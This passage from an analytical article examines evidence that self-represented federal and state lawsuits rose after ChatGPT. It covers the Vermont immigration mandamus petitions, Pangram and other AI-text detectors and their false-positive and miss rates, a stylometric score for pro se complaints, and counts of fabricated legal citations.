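| Intellectual property | +0.14 |
| Social Security | −2.31 |
| Immigration | −3.73 |

The results broadly agree with Shah and Levy's. Civil rights and property cases rose sharply, while intellectual property cases, which include patents, barely changed. In civil rights, the pro se share was falling by about 0.4 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and rose by about 4.7 points a year afterward.

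The two largest increases also show that the past share is a poor guide to growth. Civil rights cases started at 28.16% and other statutory cases at 11.23%, but other statutory cases rose more. Relative to their starting points, other statutory cases rose by 74% and civil rights cases by 26%.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that the amount at stake and the need for specialized legal knowledge may explain some of the differences. Someone whose claim has serious practical consequences may still want a lawyer, and a general-purpose chatbot may be less useful in a technical field such as patents. The study does not test these explanations.

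### The conflict over immigration and benefits

In their conclusion, Shah and Levy say the largest pro se increases were in civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals. But in the Miami study, the pro se share fell in immigration and Social Security. Shah and Levy themselves also put Social Security disability appeals and most immigration suits other than detainee petitions in the complex group, where they say little changed.

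The two studies could both be right about immigration. The number of people suing alone can rise while their share falls, if the number of cases filed by lawyers grows faster. Lawsuits over delays in immigration applications were already increasing before ChatGPT. TRAC counted 4,347 in fiscal 2021 and projected 6,276 for fiscal 2022. Lawyers probably filed most of them, since only 6% of cases under the code that covers these suits were pro se in the years before AI.

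The claim about benefits is harder to defend. Federal courts received 15,641 Social Security cases in fiscal 2025, according to U.S. Courts, compared with about 17,900 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 in Shah and Levy's data. The pro se share is also lower, so the number of people appealing benefits decisions without a lawyer has probably fallen. Shah and Levy give no figures after 2022 for individual codes that would show otherwise.

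They also say that a disproportionate share of cases in the three categories are against federal defendants, and warn that government agencies could face more lawsuits than they can answer. The first point fits immigration and Social Security, but not civil rights. The US government was a party in 2,037 of about 52,400 civil rights cases in fiscal 2025, or 4%, compared with 16% of all civil cases. Most of the growth in civil rights suits is therefore probably in cases against other defendants.

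### The Vermont petitions

Pro se cases in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to 307 in fiscal 2023 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. The increase came from immigration applicants suing the director of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides applications for green cards and citizenship. Some had waited two years or more for a routine decision. The applicants asked the court for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring an official to carry out a duty, in these cases deciding their applications.

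The applicants chose Vermont because its court is small and fast. Permissive rules about where to sue the government allowed them to file there. According to Shah and Levy, in 2023 members of online immigration communities began sharing instructions for writing these petitions with AI and filing them in Vermont without a lawyer.

Shah and Levy reproduce parts of one guide from Reddit, which lists the officials to name as defendants. Its author had Microsoft Copilot draft a petition, then paid a lawyer on the freelance website Fiverr $150 to review and polish it. This approach falls between the model's two ways of suing, since the author bought a small amount of legal help without hiring a lawyer to run the case.

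This is the most direct evidence in the paper that people used AI to file lawsuits they might not otherwise have filed. It doesn't show how much of the surge depended on AI. The Reddit guide dates from December 2024, after the peak year had ended, so it cannot have started the surge. Petitions about the same kind of delay by the same agency are also similar, and applicants could have copied a shared template without a chatbot. Long waits gave them a reason to sue regardless of AI. TRAC (2023) reported a record 943 immigration lawsuits nationwide in February 2023, with suits over delays driving the growth.

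Vermont is also a problem for the split between simple and complex cases. These petitions fall under code 465, "other immigration actions", which is in the complex group because so few people used to file such cases alone. The model can still explain what happened. AI can easily draft a short, repetitive petition, so the value of a lawyer may have dropped sharply, and many applicants may already have been close to suing. Neither could be inferred from the low share of cases under this code that people used to file alone.

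Even in fiscal 2024, the peak year, leaving out Vermont lowers the national pro se share in the Integrated Database only from 17.09% to 16.61%. The effect on Vermont's federal court was far greater, with pro se cases making up about four-fifths of the civil cases it received in 2025.

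## How the study measured AI-written text in complaints

To measure how common AI-written complaints are, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints from each calendar year, 2019 through 2026, and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, an AI-text detector sold by Pangram Labs of Brooklyn. The filing counts show only that more people are suing without a lawyer, and the Vermont guide is a single example of one of them drafting with a chatbot.

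The study used the 800 complaints from the first four years to test the detector, Pangram. Nearly all of them predate ChatGPT, so any that Pangram flagged as AI-written were almost certainly false positives.

### Choosing the complaints

For each year, Shah and Levy picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day in the RECAP archive. They took only the first docket entry and kept it if it passed three tests:

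- Its description included the word "complaint" or "petition".
- Its nature-of-suit code was not one for prisoners' cases.
- The PDF held at least 500 characters of text, since some files in the archive are blank apart from a header.

They repeated this until they had 200 complaints for the year. Choosing the day first makes a case from a quiet day more likely to be selected than one from a busy day, but that probably matters little.

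The second test excluded nothing, which is surprising because prisoners' petitions made up about 18% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025. A sample of 1,600 that mirrored the courts' caseload would include about 280 of them. Roughly nine in ten of the prisoners who filed these petitions had no lawyer, so the absence of such petitions from the sample suggests that the archive holds very few papers from people who represent themselves.

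The third test may have removed some complaints filed on paper. When a clerk scans a handwritten complaint, the PDF contains only a picture unless software has converted it to text. Such complaints rarely contain AI writing, so removing them would slightly raise the AI share.

The 2026 sample covers less than twelve weeks, because the paper is dated March 20. The other samples each cover a full year.

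PACER adds a header with the court's name, the filing date and the case caption to each document. Shah and Levy removed this header from each complaint and sent all the remaining text to Pangram.

### What counts as a hit

Shah and Levy flagged a complaint when Pangram gave it a "strictly positive probability" of being AI-generated. The rule must be stricter in practice than that wording suggests, because it flagged only one of the 800 early complaints. Taken literally, it would flag nearly all of them, since a classifier rarely gives a probability of exactly zero.

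The likely explanation is how Pangram handles long documents. According to NeurIPS, an AI research conference that checked submissions with Pangram in 2026, the software divides a document into windows of text, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged, which is exactly zero if it flagged none. If Shah and Levy used this kind of score, a hit means that Pangram flagged at least one window.

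A hit doesn't show how much of a complaint AI wrote. A 40-page complaint with one flagged passage counts the same as one that a chatbot wrote from start to finish. NeurIPS warns that even a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote every word, only that many parts show substantial AI use. A complaint that a person wrote and a chatbot then polished could also produce a hit.

Version 3.0 of Pangram has four categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated, which could have separated some of these cases. The company admits that the boundaries between the categories are "more of an art than a science", according to The Decoder. Shah and Levy report only whether each complaint was a hit, and they don't say which version they used when they describe their procedure.

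### The results

| Year of filing | Hits | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The last column gives the range of true rates that fit each sample reasonably well. It uses the Wilson method, which Shah and Levy also used for the error bars on their chart. For a share p in a sample of n complaints, the two ends of the interval are

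(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.18 and n = 200, the midpoint is 18.6% and the margin is 5.3 points on either side. "One in five" is inside that range, but so is one in seven.

One mistake in 800 is a very low false-positive rate, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag one or two of every 200 complaints. Such errors could explain hardly any of the 36 flagged complaints in 2026, but they could explain both of those in 2023, so the 1.0% for that year is weak evidence that anyone was using AI.

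The intervals for 2025 and 2026 overlap, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. These calculations account only for random variation in which complaints were sampled. They don't correct for differences between the complaints in RECAP and those that courts receive.

### Whose complaints were they?

Shah and Levy do not report separate figures for the lawyers' complaints and the pro se complaints in their sample. Cohen-Sasson examined pro se complaints alone, but scored their writing style instead of using a detector.

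Lawyers very probably filed some of the 36 flagged complaints. At the fiscal 2025 national pro se share of 16.8%, the sample of 200 would contain only about 34 complaints filed without a lawyer. That share may have been higher by early 2026, but pro se complaints are underrepresented in RECAP, and it is unlikely that all of those in the sample contained AI text.

In his critique for Georgetown Law, Jason Tashea quotes the study's sentence about the rise from 1.0% to 18.0% and wrongly adds in brackets that it refers to filings by self-represented litigants. He also treats the 1,600 complaints as central to the paper, but Shah and Levy's filing counts don't depend on the AI detector.

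Wheeler (2026), a data analyst, makes a different mistake in the post *Pangram is good*, which cites what are evidently the same results, with 66 detections and one false positive in 800, but calls the documents legal briefs rather than complaints. A brief argues a point of law to a judge, usually later in a case, and lawyers and litigants may use AI differently when writing one. Wheeler also calls the test independent. Shah and Levy ran it themselves, though they thank Pangram Labs for access to the detector.

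### Is 18% a lower bound?

Shah and Levy think the true share of complaints with AI text is probably higher than 18%. They reason that RECAP overrepresents complaints filed by lawyers, so if people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, a representative sample would contain more complaints with AI text.

The researchers did not test that condition. It is plausible, but lawyers have AI drafting tools too. If the detector flags lawyers' complaints more often than pro se ones, correcting the mix would lower the figure.

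The correction would probably be small in either case. Suppose 20 of the 200 complaints from early 2026 were pro se, and half of those were hits. The other 26 hits would come from the 180 complaints filed by lawyers, a rate of about 14%. Raising the pro se share from 10% to 16.8% would increase the overall rate from 18% to about 20%.

The argument also assumes that the pro se complaints in RECAP are typical of all pro se complaints, and that the lawyers' complaints there are typical of all lawyers' complaints. Shah and Levy could think of only one way pro se complaints might be overrepresented after 2022: chatbots might encourage users to upload their complaints or install the RECAP extension. They tried several popular AI tools and could not get any of them to do either.

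The archive could also contain too many AI-written complaints if journalists and researchers are especially likely to look up lawsuits that seem AI-written. This could affect the newest sample most, because people had only a few weeks to look up complaints from early 2026 but years to look up those from 2019. There is no evidence of how often people looked up complaints for this reason.

A better reason to treat 18% as an undercount is that detectors miss some AI text. How much they miss depends on how they work and on how people use AI.

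### How Pangram works

Some detectors flag predictable text as suspicious because language models write by choosing likely next words. Emi and Spero (2024) explain in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that this method fails on well-known human documents in the models' training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. The method could also be unreliable for complaints, which repeat stock legal phrases.

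Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram Labs, instead trained a neural network on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI model. The AI text, which they call a "synthetic mirror", has the same topic and roughly the same length as the human one. To mirror a restaurant review, for example, they give the AI model the restaurant's name, the star rating and the word count. Since the two texts match in subject, the network has to learn differences in style.

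They then ran the network on about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier and collected examples it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They made mirrors of those examples, added both to the training set and retrained the network. By their figures, repeating this process cut the false-positive rate on human texts kept out of training from 2.29% to 0.02%.

The pool consisted of reviews, books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia articles, student essays and similar writing. Emi and Spero list no court filings. Their experiment with email gives some idea of how Pangram handles an unfamiliar kind of text. When they left email out of the training data, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in a large archive from the energy company Enron. After they added email, it made no errors on 1,000 Enron emails held out of training.

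### The benchmark behind the choice of Pangram

Shah and Levy chose Pangram based on one comparison of detectors, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They had each of four AI models write a counterpart to every passage, then tested Pangram, two commercial rivals (GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and a free detector.

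Each detector gives a passage a score, and the user chooses the cut-off score for counting it as AI-written. With a cut-off of 0.5 or above, Pangram flagged none of the human passages. At 0.1, the lowest cut-off tested, it flagged 0.1% of them. It missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of the AI passages, depending on the model and the cut-off.

Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories.

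These results are strong, but the task was narrower than the one in Shah and Levy's study. Every passage was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, and even the novel excerpts, the longest group, averaged under 1,000 words. Many complaints are much longer and could combine a person's own account with paragraphs from a chatbot. Jabarian and Imas also expect detectors' accuracy to change as AI models and humanizers improve, and recommend regular retesting.

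### A proprietary tool and no legal text

Outsiders can't inspect how Pangram classifies text, which is why Tashea calls it a black box and AI detection a suspect research method. But they can measure how often it mislabels human writing as AI-written, as Shah and Levy did with the 800 early complaints.

The detector's secrecy is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to repeat the study, because Pangram Labs retires old versions and a new one may flag different complaints. Another company's detector may also give different results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labeled 108 of 500 news articles as human after Pangram had labeled all 500 as AI-generated. Running a second detector on the 1,600 complaints would have shown how far the 18% depends on Pangram.

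Tashea also objects, correctly, that the benchmark contains no legal text. But the detector did not flag many complaints from before 2023, which are the same kind of document as the later ones, so legal language itself is unlikely to set it off.

The false-positive rate is less certain for pro se complaints, which differ in style from lawyers' work. If 80 of the 800 early complaints were pro se and none was flagged as AI-written, the true false-positive rate for such complaints could still be 4% or 5%.

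Another weakness is the rule that any positive score counts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran Pangram on essays from applicants to a US master's program. Pangram labeled no more than 0.1% of the pre-ChatGPT essays in any year as AI-written. When they also counted essays labeled "mixed", the share rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%. At those rates, Shah and Levy would have had 11 to 22 false positives in their early complaints. They had one, so either Pangram makes fewer such errors on complaints than on essays or their rule was stricter than it sounds.

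### Newer tests of false positives

Researchers have published several independent tests of Pangram since the study, and most found very few false positives. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 version on 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific papers, and Pangram flagged none. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports one false positive in 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports no false positives in a November test of version 4.1.

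*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) is more critical of Pangram, reporting that it flagged 14.9% of original research abstracts, compared with the company's claim of a false-positive rate under 1%. But the abstracts date from 2023 to 2025, when many researchers were already using chatbots, so some or most of those flags may be correct. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by testing Pangram on complaints from before 2023.

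Pangram is also unlikely to be flagging more professional writing of every kind after 2022. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used it on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024 and found some AI-generated text in 105 (0.3%).

### Non-native English

Tashea cites a Stanford study which found that AI detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers. Such a bias would be a serious flaw in research on people without lawyers, many of whom are immigrants. But the Stanford researchers tested older detectors. Emi and Spero ran Pangram on the 91 English-test essays from that study and got no false positives. On 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities, its false positive rate was 0.09%.

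Those are the company's own results. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants, which is some independent support, but their main detector was GPTZero. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Pangram 3.3, from May 2026, produces fewer false positives on non-native writing, so the earlier version Shah and Levy used presumably produced more.

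The 800 early complaints can't show whether the detector wrongly flags non-native English, because Shah and Levy did not know which filers were non-native speakers and because lawyers probably wrote most of the documents. But the complaints do make it hard to attribute the later rise to this bias, since a biased detector would have made the same errors in 2019. Bias could produce the rise only if far more non-native speakers began writing complaints after 2022. That may have happened in Vermont, but Vermont's cases are a tiny part of the national total.

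### Paraphrased and mixed text

Tashea's remaining concern is AI text that detectors miss. The critique cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%, and other research showing that detectors are less accurate on documents that mix human and AI writing. The 800 early complaints can't show how much AI text Pangram misses, because they contain essentially none.

The 70.3% figure is for DetectGPT, an early research tool that relies on how predictable the text is. Pangram does better, but newer tests show that its success depends heavily on how people produce the text. Epoch AI gave three AI models simple requests, such as a short story about a lost dog, and Pangram caught all 297 of the texts they wrote. When Epoch AI showed the models five passages by one author and asked them to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations overall and 25% of the scientific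 ones.

To test Pangram on rewritten text, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models reduce human-written abstracts to key points and then expand the points into new abstracts. They counted a result as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human, which is close to Shah and Levy's rule. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Muse-Glimmer was the newest of the 23 models and came out after the complaints in the study were filed, so its miss rate is a poor guide to Pangram's accuracy on the 2026 sample. But across all the models, Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the abstracts, depending on the scientific field.

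If Pangram missed a third of complaints with AI text, the true share in the early 2026 sample would be about 27% instead of 18%. The miss rate for complaints is unknown, but it may be lower than for abstracts because a long complaint contains many windows and one flagged window is enough to count it.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that more than 96% of AI rewrites escaped Pangram after being processed by the humanizer Undetectable AI. Pangram did far better against StealthGPT in Jabarian and Imas's test. Most people who file complaints have less reason than students to pay for a humanizer. They probably more often rewrite a chatbot's draft with their own facts and wording.

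## Other measurements of AI writing in court papers

Shah and Levy's 18% figure depends on one commercial detector and a sample that includes both lawyers' and pro se complaints. Two other studies from 2026 used different methods to look for AI writing in complaints. Cohen-Sasson scored the writing style of the 12,842 pro se complaints in the Miami study. A Stanford group recalibrated existing detectors for legal language and ran them on complaints from state courts.

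### The Miami style score

The Miami score uses a simple formula that, unlike Pangram's, anyone can inspect. It combines three features of a complaint's text:

- **Variation in sentence length.** AI models tend to write sentences of similar length, so low variation counts as a sign of AI.
- **Marker words.** Some words are much more common in AI text than in human writing. "Delve" is the best-known example.
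- **Lexical diversity.** This is the share of different words in a short stretch of text, such as 50 words, averaged over every such stretch in the document. AI text tends to repeat itself less.

Each complaint gets a rank from 0 to 1 on each of three features, with higher ranks for text that looks more like AI. Cohen-Sasson describes the score as the average of the three ranks, but flags complaints that score above 2.25, and the average can't exceed 1. The score is almost certainly the sum of the ranks, since 2.25 is three times 0.75. If so, a complaint with ranks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 would score 2.30 and be flagged as AI, even though its third rank is below 0.75.

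### Why the result is a net increase

Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed. If the three features were unrelated, about 7% of the earlier complaints would score above the 2.25 threshold by chance. Cohen-Sasson therefore subtracts the share of earlier complaints that pass the threshold from the share of later ones. The difference is 13.9 percentage points for freely drafted complaints, 4.3 points for those on court forms, and 9.8 points for the two groups together.

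The raw share of flagged complaints is higher. Among freely drafted complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the score flagged 14.9% in the Ninth Circuit, the group of western states with the lowest rate Cohen-Sasson reports, and 33.3% in the Tenth Circuit. If the national share was around a fifth, as a 7% baseline would imply, about one in three flagged complaints would probably have passed the threshold without AI. The score can't identify which ones, so any comparison between flagged and unflagged complaints is somewhat blurred.

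The 13.9% is also not the share of people who used AI, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain the law, translate a passage or tidy a few sentences may leave no trace the score can detect. The figure could be too high if the people who began suing after 2022 have more schooling than earlier pro se plaintiffs, because their complaints might use a wider vocabulary even without AI.

As Cohen-Sasson expected, the rise was smaller among form complaints. But a form's standard wording would hide a change in style whatever its cause, so the contrast doesn't show whether AI or a different group of plaintiffs caused the rise.

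### Four checks on the score

Cohen-Sasson compared the quarterly share of flagged complaints with ChatGPT's weekly users and with Google searches for "AI". The rank correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exactly the same order, was about 0.94 for both. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because many things grew steadily between 2023 and 2025, and any of them would correlate strongly with the flags over 11 or 12 quarters. Still, the flags would have looked doubtful if they had jumped before many people were using chatbots.

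Each feature also moved in the expected direction. In freely drafted complaints, variation in sentence length fell by 5.8%, marker words became 5.8% more frequent and lexical diversity rose by 1.0%. These changes are small, but they are averages over all the complaints, including those written without AI. Because all three features moved as expected, it is unlikely that one quirk, such as a newly fashionable word, produced the whole result.

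The most informative check is whether the three features appear in the same complaints. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of complaints were above the 75th percentile on all three, 1.33 times the 1.56% expected by chance (a quarter of a quarter of a quarter). Afterward, 8.31% were above all three cut-offs, 2.60 times what chance would give. A group of complaints drafted with similar tools would produce this kind of clustering, while a slight drift in everyone's writing would make each feature more common but wouldn't by itself make them cluster.

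Cohen-Sasson treats the clustering as separate evidence because the score doesn't require all three features. But the clustering is only partly separate from the score, since a complaint above all three cut-offs always scores more than 2.25.

In the last check, Cohen-Sasson varies the threshold. The net increase is 15.4 points at a threshold of 2.00 and 10.3 points at 2.50.

None of these checks tests the score on complaints known to be AI-written, so it is unclear what fraction of AI-drafted complaints the score catches.

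### More citations to the law

Cohen-Sasson also counted references to court decisions, federal statutes and federal regulations. The median AI-flagged complaint in the freely drafted group had 6.01 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 for all freely drafted complaints from before ChatGPT. In a 3,000-word complaint, that is about 18 citations instead of 12.

The gap is smaller when both groups date from after ChatGPT's release. Unflagged complaints from that period had a median of 4.40, so the flagged ones were 37% denser. This comparison is fairer because it removes the effect of any general change in how people write complaints. It still doesn't show that AI added the citations, because people whose natural style resembles AI text may always have cited more law.

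The pattern reverses for complaints filed on court forms, where flagged complaints had 4.44 citations per 1,000 words and unflagged ones had 5.79. The flag may be detecting something different in forms, which is a reason to put less weight on the 4.3% figure.

A count of citations doesn't show whether the cases exist or support the argument. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not work on the Stanford study, similarly told Focal News that AI drafting "doesn't imply anything about quality" (*Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*, 2026). The outcomes of the flagged cases in the Miami study better indicate whether the extra citations helped.

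### The Stanford study of state courts

Shah and Levy recommend repeating their study with state court data, which makes the weaknesses of AI detectors especially important, according to Georgetown Law's critique. In November 2026, researchers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab published *Detection Objection*, a paper on AI text in complaints from four state courts, and described it in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. They call it the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

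The main results cover San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in California. More than a third of the civil complaints filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In Santa Clara, which includes much of Silicon Valley, the share had been near zero in 2022.

The excluded debt cases make up a large part of state courts' work. Debt collectors typically file many near-identical complaints from templates and have little need for a chatbot. Including their cases would probably have lowered the overall figure of "more than a third," which is not a share of all civil lawsuits.

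Focal News reports that among Santa Clara complaints filed without a lawyer, the share with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. Among complaints filed by lawyers, the share was about a third in 2026. If lawyers filed the great majority of complaints that year, the overall share would be only a little above a third. For example, it would be about 37% if 10% of complaints were filed without a lawyer.

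Pro se complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI about twice as often as lawyers' complaints did, which supports the assumption behind Shah and Levy's lower-bound argument. But if the county's pro se share was that low, most of the AI-assisted complaints still came from lawyers. That makes it more likely that lawyers wrote many of the 36 complaints Pangram flagged in the federal sample.

### Calibrating detectors with fake citations

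Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats stock passages, which Stanford HAI says gives detectors fewer clues. The researchers found that Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either failed to detect AI in court filings or needed extensive tuning to do so.

Tuning a detector requires documents that AI certainly helped to write. The researchers found them in a public database of cases where judges criticized someone for citing fictitious authorities. Damien Charlotin, of the business school HEC Paris, runs the database. Lawyers and litigants rarely invent a whole court decision themselves, so a fake one is strong evidence of AI use. According to Focal News, the researchers used nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations and combined them with comparison documents in a test set called PhantomDocket.

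They also developed ScoreMix, a method that turns a detector's scores into an estimate of how common AI text is. It estimates the share of filings that look more like those with fake citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

A simpler, standard correction shows why calibration can change the answer so much. Suppose a detector flags 5% of filings from before ChatGPT and 60% of filings with fake citations. If it flags 30% of this year's complaints, the estimated share with AI text is

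(30 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 45%

because the detector misses far more AI text than it wrongly flags. The correction can also go the other way. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, raw counts from an open Pangram detector were well above the corrected estimates for the years before chatbots became common.

The Stanford researchers describe their estimates as conservative. That is plausible, because someone who checks the citations and rewrites a chatbot's draft will produce a document less like the ones in the database. However, Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves. A detector tuned on their filings may be less accurate on lawyers' complaints.

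### The researchers' doubts about detection

One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Stanford HAI calls this a "cautionary tale" for anyone trying to detect AI in specialized writing.

It also casts doubt on Shah and Levy's 18%, which is more likely to be too low than too high. A setting loose enough to flag 98% of complaints would very likely have flagged many of their 800 early complaints, but theirs flagged only one. The Stanford group's trouble with Pangram suggests that Shah and Levy's setting may have been too strict and missed some AI writing.

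*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) also suggests that formal language alone doesn't make Pangram flag text as AI-written. Atkinson and O'Bryan, with some funding from Pangram, ran it on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources. One source was the Federal Register, the daily journal of US government rules and notices, whose prose is close to legal writing. Pangram found no sign of AI in the sampled Federal Register documents, even those from 2026, although it did in essays from an Army journal.

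The Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style", KQED reports. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, told Focal News that many people without lawyers use chatbots instead of searching the internet or going to a library. If they then write the complaint themselves, it may contain no AI text for a detector to find.

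### Comparing the three studies

| Study | Court | Complaints | Method | Period | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal | By lawyers and pro se, without prisoners' cases | Pangram, counting any positive score | Early 2026 | 18% |
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal | Pro se only, freely drafted, in civil rights and other statutory cases | Style score, minus the share flagged before ChatGPT | December 2022 to September 2025 | 13.9% |
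| Stanford HAI | Santa Clara and San Francisco counties | By lawyers and pro se, without debt collection | Detectors calibrated on filings with fake citations | 2026 | More than a third |

Cohen-Sasson's Miami figure, which covers only pro se complaints, is lower than Shah and Levy's 18% mainly because the two cover different periods. The Miami figure averages almost three years, starting when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT, while the 18% comes from a few weeks in 2026. Over calendar years 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 30 of Shah and Levy's 600 complaints, or 5%. The Miami figure for roughly the same period is 9.8% with form complaints included, and higher without them. The higher rate in Miami is what one would expect if people without lawyers use AI more.

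The Miami and Stanford results are also fairly close for similar people at a similar time. The Santa Clara figure for pro se complaints in 2024 is 19%. Cohen-Sasson's figure for freely drafted federal pro se complaints is 13.9% in the later period, which has its midpoint in spring 2024.

The gap between 18% and "more than a third" is harder to explain. In Santa Clara, 72% of pro se complaints and a third of the rest had AI text. At those rates, a federal court where 16.8% of complaints in 2026 were pro se would have AI text in about 40% of its complaints, more than twice Shah and Levy's figure.

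Part of the gap could come from timing, because their sample ends in March and the share was rising quickly. Pangram may also have missed a lot of AI text that the calibrated detectors caught. People in Silicon Valley may also use AI more, although the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, had the lowest rate in the Miami study. The results describe different courts, people and months, so they don't contradict one another, but they leave the true federal rate for 2026 quite uncertain. The rate seems more likely to be above 18% than below it.

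### Counting fabricated citations

Counting fake citations is a narrower way to measure AI use that doesn't require a text detector. In early April 2026, Charlotin's count was more than 1,200 cases worldwide, about 800 of them in US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the count had reached 2,203 by October, including 1,264 cases from 2026.

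Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. The Princeton team's blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, shows growth both among lawyers and among people without lawyers. The team combined its own search with other trackers, so adding its totals to Charlotin's could count some filings twice.

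Each case is much stronger evidence of AI use than a detector's flag, but the total is a poor measure of how common AI use is. It leaves out AI users whose citations were real or whose fake citations went unnoticed. It can also grow because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to check. Two thousand cases worldwide over several years is few compared with the 41,490 pro se lawsuits that US federal courts received in fiscal 2025, let alone the number of documents filed in them.

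Software that checked every citation in a large random sample of filings would give a better estimate of how many contain fake citations. Liu and colleagues tested five AI models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real, was only 55.0%. Together those figures imply that about six in ten of the errors it flagged were false alarms. Newer models may do better, but at that rate a person would have to review everything the software flagged before anyone could use the results for such an estimate.

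## Whether AI caused the rise

Everyone in the United States got access to ChatGPT on the same day, so its effect on lawsuits is hard to isolate because there is no similar group without access for comparison. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they can only compare filings from before and after 2022, so they do not claim that AI caused the rise.

The paper disclaims a causal finding, but its conclusion calls the rise "technology-driven", and Shah told Law360 Pulse that hardly anything except a general-purpose technology fits the results. Researcher Or Cohen-Sasson, whose Miami study also disclaims a causal finding, told the same publication that "it has to be something to do with the emergence of AI". Jason Tashea, who wrote Georgetown Law's critique and works at the National Center for State Courts, disagrees and says nobody has answered the important question: "Is AI driving litigation that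 otherwise would not have come to court?"

### Two flat decades, then a nationwide rise

The best argument that AI caused the rise is that the pro se share had barely moved before. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of AI's effects on legal services, found that the share in 89 federal districts averaged 10.7% from fiscal 2005 to 2022 and stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year was from the average, was 0.8 percentage points. In fiscal 2025 the share was 16.8%, about six points and more than seven standard deviations above the average. Ordinary year-to-year variation can't explain that, so something new must have happened, though not necessarily AI.

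The rise also happened almost everywhere. Shah and Levy reason that a local cause, such as one court's new policy or a law school's clinic, would raise filings in only a few places. Only six states, including Alaska, Montana, Nevada and Wyoming, failed to pass their old peak. The paper's list of districts shows Arizona below its old peak instead of Alaska, but the two states' figures seem to be swapped. The paper gives Alaska an earlier peak of 519 cases and Arizona one of 183, while U.S. Courts counted 129 in Alaska and 621 in Arizona in fiscal 2025.

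The spread of the rise across districts rules out local causes, but national causes other than AI could still explain it. In the same list, about 40 of the 90 districts had their earlier peak between fiscal 2009 and 2013, during or soon after the Great Recession. A weak economy can apparently also raise pro se filings in much of the country at once.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* tries to supply the missing comparison group by using prisoners, most of whom have little or no internet access. For each year, it subtracts the pro se share of prisoners' cases from the pro se share of all other civil cases. If courts had changed how they record self-representation, both shares would have moved and the difference would have stayed the same. But the difference widened by an average of 4.2 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, with no effect in the first year and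 a growing effect in the next two.

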